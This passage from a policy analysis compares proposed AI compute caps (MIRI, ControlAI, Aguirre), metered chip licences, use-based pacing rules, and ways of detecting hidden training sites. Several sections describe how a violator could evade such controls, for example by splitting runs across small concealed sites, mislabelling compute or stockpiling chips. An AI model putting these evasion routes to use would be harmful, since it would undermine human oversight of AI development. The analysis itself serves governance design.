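The paired figures make proposals easier to compare, but a violator doesn't have to use the hardware limit paired with a given total. An unlicensed site might attempt a run far above the upper limit, and a large licensed site might exceed the lower one. The table below gives the time for each combination at full utilisation.

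| Speed | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 116 days | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |

Small sites that obey the hardware rules pose almost no risk of a run above 10²⁷ FLOP. A site just below ControlAI's licensing threshold would need three centuries to reach that total, and one just below Aguirre's verification threshold would need 32 years. If the danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, both thresholds could be considerably higher.

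The caps give the least protection at large licensed sites. A company licensed to run a data centre at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ControlAI's reported maximum, may not train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP without a separate training licence. But it could pass that total in 12 days at full utilisation, or 29 days at 40%. In Aguirre's scheme, a company with 10²⁰ FLOP/s could pass the same total in 28 hours at full utilisation. A licence for fast hardware therefore has to come with continuous monitoring or with controls on the chips themselves.

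The same is true of MIRI's agreement. A monitored facility with 100,000 H100s, training in 8-bit at 50% utilisation, has a useful speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. No realistic response could be completed in that time unless inspectors were already present. A lower training limit leaves less time to respond, because the hardware in a large data centre can reach it sooner.

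MIRI acknowledges that large secret clusters would remain a problem under its agreement. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, training in 8-bit at 50% utilisation, would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

### Why MIRI's limits are so low

MIRI begins the explanation of its figures by acknowledging that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an AI that could do AI research on its own. Developers can use the size of a training run to predict a model's average error at guessing the next piece of text, but that error is a poor guide to what the model can do in the real world. The predictions also assume that training methods and data quality stay the same, but both are improving rapidly.

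MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It worries that current frontier models may be close to dangerous in the relevant sense, since AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. MIRI therefore prefers to keep new training well below the frontier, though it doesn't claim that current models are already dangerous in this sense. The agreement would still let people use existing models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the low limit restricts users less than it first appears to.

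The delay before any agreement takes effect is another reason to set a low limit. MIRI imagines a delay of one or two years, during which better methods would let a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produce a more capable model than it could today. Some near-frontier models have already been trained with only a few times as much compute as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴.

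The strongest reason for a higher limit is that inspectors find large projects more easily. MIRI points out that a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a 10²⁴ FLOP run on 1,000. It gave this little weight, and it concedes that authorities probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, a breakout time that matches the formula for 8-bit training at 50% utilisation. MIRI says such a run would be unprecedentedly long and claims only that it "might be detected". Two years is twice the breakout time that the United States sought from Iran, but it helps only if investigators can find a machine that fits in a single room.

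The hardware limit does not enforce the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP. At the same speed, 16 H100s pass it in about a week, and a single H100 does so in 116 days. MIRI chose 10²² so that hobbyists and ordinary users wouldn't break the rules by accident, and it seems reasonable for that purpose. More importantly, the agreement also relies on the threshold to guard against new training methods. Inspectors would check that monitored runs use only methods that predate the agreement, and MIRI says it is gambling that any methods people discover illegally afterwards will not be enough to produce superintelligence with 10²² FLOP. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could try such a method with ten times that compute in 73 days. MIRI's assumption should therefore hold for runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, or at least for as much compute as a small cluster can use before anyone finds it.

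ControlAI and Aguirre give fewer reasons for their exact numbers, and both would let authorities change them. ControlAI would give this power to an AI Safety Board within the regulator. Under Aguirre's scheme, an international agency could lower the limits as algorithms improve or raise them if developers could guarantee safety. To encourage companies to stay well below the limits, his appendixes also propose making developers of highly general, capable and autonomous AI strictly liable for any harm it causes. Developers would be exempt if they kept both training compute and inference speed under thresholds at least ten times lower than the bans, at no more than 10²⁶ FLOP and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

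Who adopts the limits matters as much as their level. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes banning new data centres in the United States alone, because this would be a form of unilateral disarmament and other countries could still develop superintelligence. It favours a global prohibition through conditional agreements, so that no country has to restrain itself while its rivals continue.

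### The dispute over 16 chips

When MIRI's researchers presented their agreement on an online forum, one reader argued that a limit of 16 H100s was too strict. Assuming a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilisation, the reader calculated that 16 H100s would take 1,981 years to match the largest known training run, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is far longer than any ban is likely to last. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader thought the agreement should permit somewhat smaller ones.

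The reader then proposed a different target, that a violator should need about 50 years to reach the current frontier. Better methods might reduce the compute required by a factor of ten in that time. The violator would then need 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which 64 H100s could perform in 50 years.

One of the agreement's authors replied that the two sides had assumed training runs of different sizes, which explained most of the disagreement. MIRI's agreement bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the reader's calculation used a run 500 times as large. The author also recommended assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles each chip's speed.

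With that correction, the reader's own target allows only 32 H100s, twice as many as MIRI would allow, so the two sides were closer on hardware than they first seemed. They differed much more on how large an illegal training run to guard against and how long it should take. MIRI wants 10²⁴ FLOP to take two years, and the reader wanted 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to take 50. A cluster of 64 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months.

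The reader's allowance for better methods is the doubtful part of the calculation. Another participant objected that the past 50 years had brought much more than a tenfold improvement. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that pace, a tenfold improvement takes about two years. An agreement that also banned AI research, as MIRI's would, might slow this progress, but the reader's limit is safe only if the ban almost stops it for half a century.

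The reader's arithmetic is also too pessimistic because the formula for duration ignores memory. A third participant pointed out that 16 H100s don't have enough memory to train a frontier model at all, so the formula probably overstates what small clusters can do with very large models.

The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests an even lower limit in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. It would be illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. Eight chips would double the time needed for 10²⁴ FLOP to four years. The website acknowledges that such a rule would hamper a few people with interesting projects, but describes this as minor compared with the risk that a limit set too high could kill everyone.

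Few private individuals would notice either limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so 16 H100s are equivalent to 48 to 160 home machines. The limits would affect university laboratories and small companies, which could use larger clusters only in monitored facilities.

### What existing laws do

The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible source of "systemic risk". Its developer must meet additional requirements but may train the model at any speed. California's SB 53 also imposes duties on developers, using a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

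President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closest to the proposals in form, since it had thresholds for both total compute and speed. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Owners had to report any data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and connections of 100 gigabits per second between its machines, as Harned describes. At full utilisation, a data centre at this threshold could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 12 days. The order did not forbid training runs or data centres above the thresholds, so a company that reported its cluster could have made it ten times larger.

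The order's speed threshold was also a thousand times higher than the one at which ControlAI would require a licence. In 16-bit arithmetic, the order's threshold is equivalent to 100,000 H100s, compared with 100 for ControlAI's. An authority using the order's reports to enforce a throughput cap like ControlAI's would have known about only the largest sites.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, used the same figures for clusters but, according to Harned, did not require all the hardware to be in one data centre. The bill also added a cost threshold of $100 million, close to what Clark thought 10²⁶ FLOP would cost.

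None of these measures caps throughput. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but the threshold only triggers extra duties, so developers could still use as much hardware as they can buy.

In the United States, a cap would probably need a new law. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argued that federal agencies have only the powers Congress has given them, and that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation or capability caps. This is one reader's opinion, and an agency might try to stretch a broader power to cover caps. It could then expect a court challenge, and developers might keep expanding their hardware while the case went on.

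## Deciding what the cap counts

A law that sets a cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s must also specify which computation the cap counts. The cap could apply to each data centre, to all the chips a company owns or rents, to the work that chips do in a month, or only to certain kinds of work.

| The cap applies to | What it prevents | What it misses | Who reports what |
|---|---|---|---|
| One facility | A very fast cluster at one site | Several sites that train together | Each data-centre operator reports its chips and their speed |
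| One owner or user | A company that spreads its chips over many sites | Separate companies that pool their chips | Each company lists its sites and subsidiaries, and cloud providers identify their customers |
| One licence period | A run that reaches a large total quickly | Illegal work that fits within the allowance | Each operator accounts for its chips' use when it renews the licence |
| One use | Lawful companies putting most of their compute into stronger models | False labels, or a sudden switch to a forbidden run | Each company reports how it divided its compute, and an auditor checks |

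### Sites, owners and customers

A facility is the easiest unit to inspect because it has a fixed address and an operator who can be held responsible for the chips inside. One site needs at least 3.2 years to reach the banned total of 10²⁷ FLOP under the cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s reported in *A Narrow Path*.

Suppose one company owns ten such sites. Each obeys the cap, but together they have 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If they can train one model together, the nominal duration falls to a tenth, or 116 days. The real run would take longer because chips at distant sites would spend more time waiting for data from one another. But even at half the useful speed, it would take 232 days, a fifth of the time the cap was meant to guarantee.

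A low cap on facilities could also make inspection harder, since it encourages owners to spread their chips over more sites. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, instead recommends keeping AI chips in a few large data centres that authorities can track. Governments would do this by limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and steering those buyers towards renting from cloud providers. But a large data centre can finish an illegal run in days, so an authority that caps only facilities has to choose between many sites that are hard to track and a few that are dangerously fast.

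A cap on owners removes some of this difficulty by adding up the chips that a company and its subsidiaries control. The ten sites in the example would then count as one, and the company would be far over the limit. But the company that owns the chips is often not the one using them. A cap on owners would restrict a cloud provider that owns hundreds of thousands of chips and trains nothing, but it would miss a developer that rents all its chips from several providers.

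A US export rule of November 2026 deals with this by counting the computing power that a customer can use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued it to stop foreign companies from getting around chip export controls by renting chips in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country. This includes subsidiaries whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries.

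Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 15,840. A chip that runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit gets the same score in both formats, which avoids disputes over which format a cap should use. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives the same figure. By the formula for duration, these chips at 40% utilisation would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

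The rule also covers customers who use several sites. According to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Katten, data centres count together if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. Much of the reporting falls to the chip supplier, which must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead.

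This is the closest thing to a customer-based throughput cap in current law, but it is meant to restrict particular countries, and a licence holder may exceed the threshold. ChinaTalk points out that it doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, and doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it.

### Pooled clusters and MIRI's revised definition

Counting by owner or customer fails when separate companies cooperate, or when one company hides behind several names. MIRI's example agreement therefore defines a cluster by how chips are connected, whoever owns them. Chips belong to the same cluster if any of these is true:

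- They share a physical site.
- The total bandwidth between their host machines is greater than 25 gigabits per second.
- A network connects them to perform workloads together.

Under the original wording, owners had to register a cluster once its throughput exceeded that of 16 H100s, which the agreement puts at 15,840 trillion FLOP/s. MIRI set the connection-speed threshold at 25 gigabits per second because that is slower than the connections between AI chips but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre, so ordinary users would not form an illegal cluster by accident.

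MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarises a modelling study which found that separate clusters below the registration limit could jointly exceed proposed training limits, at extra cost. The agreement already banned this, because chips that share a workload count as one cluster wherever they are. But a violation is hard to prove, because an inspector who finds one small group of chips may see nothing that connects it to any other, and its owner can deny any connection.

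MIRI's remedy is to measure memory as well as throughput. The revised definition covers any cluster that has more than 16 H100-equivalents of throughput, or more than the 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips) that 16 H100s have. Training needs this memory to hold the model and intermediate results, and chips with the same throughput can have different amounts of it, so a throughput limit doesn't determine how much memory a site can have. Inspectors can also check memory by examining the hardware, without finding out what the chips were computing.

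MIRI claims that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and forces the violator to use five times as many sites. The extra sites probably matter more than the extra money, because a state or a rich company could pay double, but each new site needs equipment and technicians, and any of them could expose the project. MIRI expects a violator to need tens of thousands of sites.

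These figures are uncertain because they come from MIRI's own simulator, which extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried, and MIRI released them before the full study. The memory limit also affects some lawful users. If a chip had the speed of an H100 but twice the memory, a laboratory could own only eight such chips without registering.

The revised definition improves the chance of detection more than it lengthens the run, because no definition can slow chips that nobody has registered.

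### Licences that run out

A cap can also limit the total work a chip does over a period. Under a *metered licence*, like the allowances in Aguirre's scheme, a chip may do a set amount of work before it needs new permission. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that doesn't require the chip to be online. The regulator sends the owner a small file that identifies the chip and states how many clock cycles (a processor's basic time steps) it may run. The chip checks the regulator's cryptographic signature to confirm that the licence is genuine. Each licence also has a number that must be higher than any the chip has used before, so the owner can't reuse a file. The chip counts its cycles and halts when it reaches the limit.

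A meter could measure clock cycles, running time, energy, arithmetic operations or data sent to memory. Petrie prefers clock cycles, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), because they are fairly easy to track, hard to tamper with and a good proxy for operations. The regulator still has to convert them into FLOP, because they are only a proxy.

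Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a data centre receives an allowance of 10²⁵ FLOP a month. Reaching the limit takes ten monthly allowances, however fast the chips are. At 10²⁰ useful FLOP/s, the data centre would use up each allowance in 28 hours and then stop. It would reach 10²⁶ FLOP on the second day of the tenth month, so the cap guarantees a delay of slightly over nine months. Without the cap, the same hardware would take about 12 days.

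The guarantee depends on several details in the licence. Unused allowances must expire, or an operator could save up five months' worth and do half of the run in six days. The number format also matters. If the regulator converts cycles to FLOP at the 16-bit speed and the violator trains in 8-bit at twice the speed, five allowances are enough and the delay falls to about four months. The allowance must also cover all of an owner's chips together. Otherwise, ten data centres with separate allowances of 10²⁵ FLOP could reach the limit in the first month.

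*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) raises a similar concern about limits on individual chips, because a developer could divide a large run into pieces that each stay below the limit. It discusses a more ambitious design in which a secure processor beside each chip attaches a record of the computation to every intermediate result. Adding up the records would give the total for the finished model, even if the developer had trained it on many chips.

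Aguirre wants to reach a similar point in stages. In *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, companies would start by reporting good-faith estimates for their largest models every quarter. Eventually, each output would come with a cryptographic record of the model's total compute and speed.

Metering can shorten response time as well as lengthen breakout time, because an authority that suspects a violation can refuse the next licence. Aguirre suggests that a licence could require signatures from several authorities, so that no one country controls everyone's chips.

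However, this kind of meter cannot show what a chip is computing. A company that serves customers at 10²⁰ useful FLOP/s all month needs 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 26 times the allowance in the example and more than enough for the forbidden run. An authority could grant that much only if it had another way to check what the chips were doing.

### How ready the chips are

Tracking technology is further along than enforcement technology. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. This would help an authority count the hardware at a site, but it doesn't limit what the hardware can do. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that enforcement features remain largely policy proposals, without chip designs that engineers could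 build.

Licensing through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would probably be the quickest to introduce. In 2024, Petrie aimed for a system that companies could deploy within a year, ideally by updating chips they had already sold. Intel offers a commercial precedent, since it can activate features of its Xeon processors remotely. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* described research on hardware licensing as "nascent" in 2025, and Petrie's design only switches chips on or off.

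Al Ramiah and colleagues rate firmware licensing as easy to introduce but not very resistant to tampering. Tamper-proof compute meters would be much harder to defeat, but they need several years of research and either new chips or secure modules added to old ones. Aguirre is more optimistic and writes that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of his scheme. That may be true of a version that companies would obey, but a state that physically holds the chips has far more ways to break it.

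Aguirre also proposes chips that connect only to others on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such limits speculative when built into the chip, because no existing chip has them, but considers limits on a data centre's external cabling and equipment achievable in the near term. It also quotes Petrie's warning that hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take longer still to displace old ones. A metered cap starting in the next year or two would therefore have to rely on firmware and inspectors.

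Authorities might also want a less drastic option than a halt. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* argues that switching off a whole chip disrupts other work on the same system, and proposes chips that normally run at full speed and slow down only when necessary. If engineers could build such chips, an authority could reduce a suspect facility's throughput while investigating, disrupting its lawful customers less than a shutdown would.

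### Counting only some uses

The last option is to let companies keep their hardware but restrict how they use it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that US law make frontier AI companies devote a minimum share of their compute, for example 70%, to serving outside customers. A further share, such as 25%, would go to safety research that the companies publish. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. A 100% minimum for customers would amount to a pause.

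For a company with 10²⁰ useful FLOP/s, 5% is 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 231 days at that rate, compared with 12 on the whole fleet. But a percentage cap is weaker than a cap in FLOP/s because it grows with the company's hardware. If the company doubled its hardware, the run would take only 116 days and still comply with the rule.

Publication is meant to spare auditors from judging which research is about safety. A company that used the safety share to make its models more capable would pay for the work and then give the results to its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start this share at about 5%, so that little would go wrong even if companies misused all of it, and raise it if the arrangement worked. It admits that too much openness could make the research less useful, because companies would keep their best code out of it.

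The proposal has several other weaknesses, most of which the AI Futures Project describes itself:

- An outside company could generate training data on its own chips and send it back. Developers could also train on records of their customers' conversations. The proposed answer is to ban both, but auditors would then have to check where training data came from.
- Companies could generate large amounts of data before the rule begins and use it later.
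- Researchers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, even if all compute went to customers.
- A constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would prefer to gain it later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can contribute more to safety research.

Auditors also need a definition of research that makes AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition where limiting compute for the activities it covers slows progress, that holds up when companies try to relabel work, and that lets experts agree on most cases. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions but leave no room for safety research or serving customers, so they propose a narrower definition. They would rather count some harmless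 work than miss work that speeds up progress.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how companies could report their compute use. Companies would log each job's chip-hours, chip type and user, plus other details that depend on the kind of work. They would sort the jobs into categories, convert the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. In their example, a company cuts research on more capable models from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%.

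Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create. They believe stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, it is more than the 5% that the August proposal would leave for improving models. Their newer plan has a looser cap of 15% on such research. They roughly estimate that starting this plan in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own successors, by a year (Larsen and Dean, 2026). They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

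Any rule about percentages also depends on knowing the total. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that auditors verify both how a company divides its known compute and that it uses no other compute. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and reports using 5,000 of them for research into stronger models. If it secretly uses another 10,000 for the same purpose, the real share is nearly 14%, not 5%. A cap by use thus needs the same inventory of chips as a cap by owner.

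The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would apply a limit by use only if automated AI research crossed a threshold that carried severe risks. The government would then encourage companies to move resources from that research to purposes such as inference and new applications. Waiting until then would cost less while the risks were low, but the authority would have to notice in time that the threshold had been crossed.

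A cap based on use slows companies that obey it, but it does little to lengthen breakout time, because the chips remain in place. A company with 10²⁰ useful FLOP/s could switch all its chips to a forbidden run and finish before its next fortnightly report. For an international agreement, the AI Futures Project recommends preparing equipment that would restrict data centres to inference, which would make the switch harder. It warns that without such preparation, countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips temporarily.

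## How much time authorities need to find and stop a hidden run

A legal cap doesn't slow hidden chips, so authorities have to find and stop an undeclared site before its run ends. Their response time has four stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | Evidence on its length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices an undeclared site or missing chips | Depends on the size of the site, and may never happen if it is small or well hidden |
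| Confirmation | Inspectors or intelligence agencies establish that the site breaks the rules | No AI cases; about six months before inspectors reached a secret Iranian plant |
| Decision | Governments agree on a response | No AI treaty cases; years in disputes with Iran |
| Intervention | Someone cuts the power, removes the chips or destroys the site | Very short at a monitored facility; unpredictable in a state that resists |

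Detection is the only stage that researchers have studied closely for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten examine it in the most detail, but they don't cover the response that follows. The best evidence on the later stages comes from nuclear disputes.

### How small a site can be before it disappears

Koopmanschap and Barten expect authorities to be able to control monitored facilities and new chips even under strict limits. In the worst case, they could cut the power to a facility or halt chip production. Finding existing, undeclared chips is harder, and it gets harder as the illegal project shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of three sizes to see where detection fails.

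| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts (MW) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings with so small a footprint |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | about 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

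Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment is the best clue to a hidden data centre in a satellite image. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100s doesn't need cooling towers, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

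Koopmanschap and Barten test this reasoning against the results of an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Their estimate that detection weakens below about 10,000 H100-equivalents depends heavily on this one study. They acknowledge this and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

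Four small facilities are too few to establish that the classifier's detection limit is 10 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might have recognised a 5 MW site. Its perfect score on large data centres also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings it would flag by mistake, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country.

A classifier is useful only if someone applies it to the right site. Researchers at Epoch AI use documents such as building permits to find a data centre's address, then check satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten expect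 satellite detection to start failing at 10 MW, a tenth of that size. They report that Epoch AI has located facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for the largest and most visible facilities.

More efficient chips will also make sites of a given power more dangerous. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that chip performance per watt grows 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold 25,600 in two years without needing more electricity or cooling.

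### Power records and human sources

Electricity records can reveal sites that look ordinary from above. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a training run draws about the same amount around the clock. But many other customers have steady demand too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably too low because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. The United States also has smelters, paper mills, chip factories and 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW load but couldn't tell from the load alone whether the site was used for AI.

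A hidden run that draws 1 MW has a load similar to a large hospital's or a cold-storage warehouse's, and one that draws 100 kW does not stand out among millions of customers. Still, power records and satellite images fail for different reasons, so investigators can shorten the list of suspects more by combining them than by using either alone.

Both methods are limited when a government is hiding the site. Utilities would have to cooperate with foreign investigators, and the project could generate its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens of megawatts or more. They think a state could secretly supply even hundreds of megawatts, though not easily.

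Builders, suppliers, technicians and researchers all know something about the project, and any of them might reveal what sensors can't detect. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably work well, and note strong precedent for both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so records from the suppliers of those components could expose a hidden site. It also suggests checking building designs for concealed rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. But small sites employ fewer people and buy less equipment, so they leave fewer of these traces.

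Sales records are better for identifying who owns chips than where the chips are. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million chips to an owner. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain untraced after further work, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

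All the size limits so far assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Monitoring internet traffic wouldn't help much, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building and the operator can disconnect the site from outside networks.

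A violator could also split the run across several small sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000, each using about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Twenty of these clusters would contain 100,000 H100s. Even if splitting the work made the run 30% longer, they would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 38 days at 40% utilisation. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards and searching for secret data centres as a supplement.

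### Why the warning must often come before the run

At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take about 3 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, 29 days for 10²⁵ and 290 days for 10²⁶. Under a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, like MIRI's, a search that began when the chips started running would have no realistic chance of stopping the run in time. Even with a limit of 10²⁵, the authorities would have to complete all four stages within a month.

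Better detection has the same effect on hidden runs as a lower cap. If the authorities could reliably find any site with more than 1,000 H100s, a single hidden site would need at least 29 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and 289 days to perform 10²⁵.

For runs that finish in days, the only useful warning comes while the violator is acquiring chips and preparing the site. Very large projects give plenty of warning. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the gigawatt-scale sites on Epoch AI's map take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Satellites can track land clearing and roofing during that time. A site for 10,000 H100s needs about a hundredth of the power of a gigawatt site and could go into an existing building, which would avoid most of the visible construction.

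Chip purchases leave evidence, but investigators often miss it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, enough for 66 sites with 10,000 each. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, less than half the median. Many of these cases came to light only after the chips were gone, too late for the purchase to serve as a warning.

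An agreement could improve on that record. Export controls try to keep chips from certain buyers but leave most of the supply chain alone. Koopmanschap and Barten instead describe a system that would track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored facility. If it worked, no new chips could reach hidden sites, and authorities would only need to find chips that were already missing when the agreement began.

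Estimates of how many chips would be missing are speculative. The AI Futures Project modelled this for Plan A, its scenario for an international deal to slow AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the Project's estimate that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in enormous data centres and customer records would lead to the rest. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the Project, quotes a second estimate that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The post says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

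That range amounts to roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. If they were all H100s, the smaller number would take about 145 days to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, and the larger about 10 days.

A violator who collects chips before the agreement exists may also break no rule by doing so. The project could be past the stage when it is easiest to notice before inspectors have any right to look. Governments that might want a cap later therefore have a reason to collect sales records and monitor large purchases now. The Institute for Progress recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation, and the agencies could start before there is a treaty.

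### From suspicion to shutdown

Suppose an analyst finds a small building with too many cooling towers. Sensors near the site could pick up vibration from its fans and compressors, even if the chips were underground. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such sensors useful only for confirmation, because someone has to place them close to a site already under suspicion, and the operator could dampen the vibration. Authorities would usually need to inspect the site to be certain.

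Under a training limit alone, inspectors would need evidence of what the chips had been computing, and the operator could delete or disguise that evidence. If owning undeclared chips above a certain throughput is itself a violation, inspectors only have to find and count the chips. A throughput cap can therefore reduce the time needed to confirm a violation as well as lengthen the run.

Governments may refuse to let inspectors in, sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart warn that a rule covering every medium-sized data centre would include those that run classified government networks. Fear of spying also obstructed the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. According to War on the Rocks, seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed inspections on the ground, which could be used to spy. The two sides could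 not agree on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz shows how long the later stages can take. An Iranian opposition group revealed the plant in August 2002, and the head of the IAEA visited it the following February. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the plant was revealed. Iran suspended enrichment for part of that time, which made the matter less urgent, and several governments preferred to negotiate.

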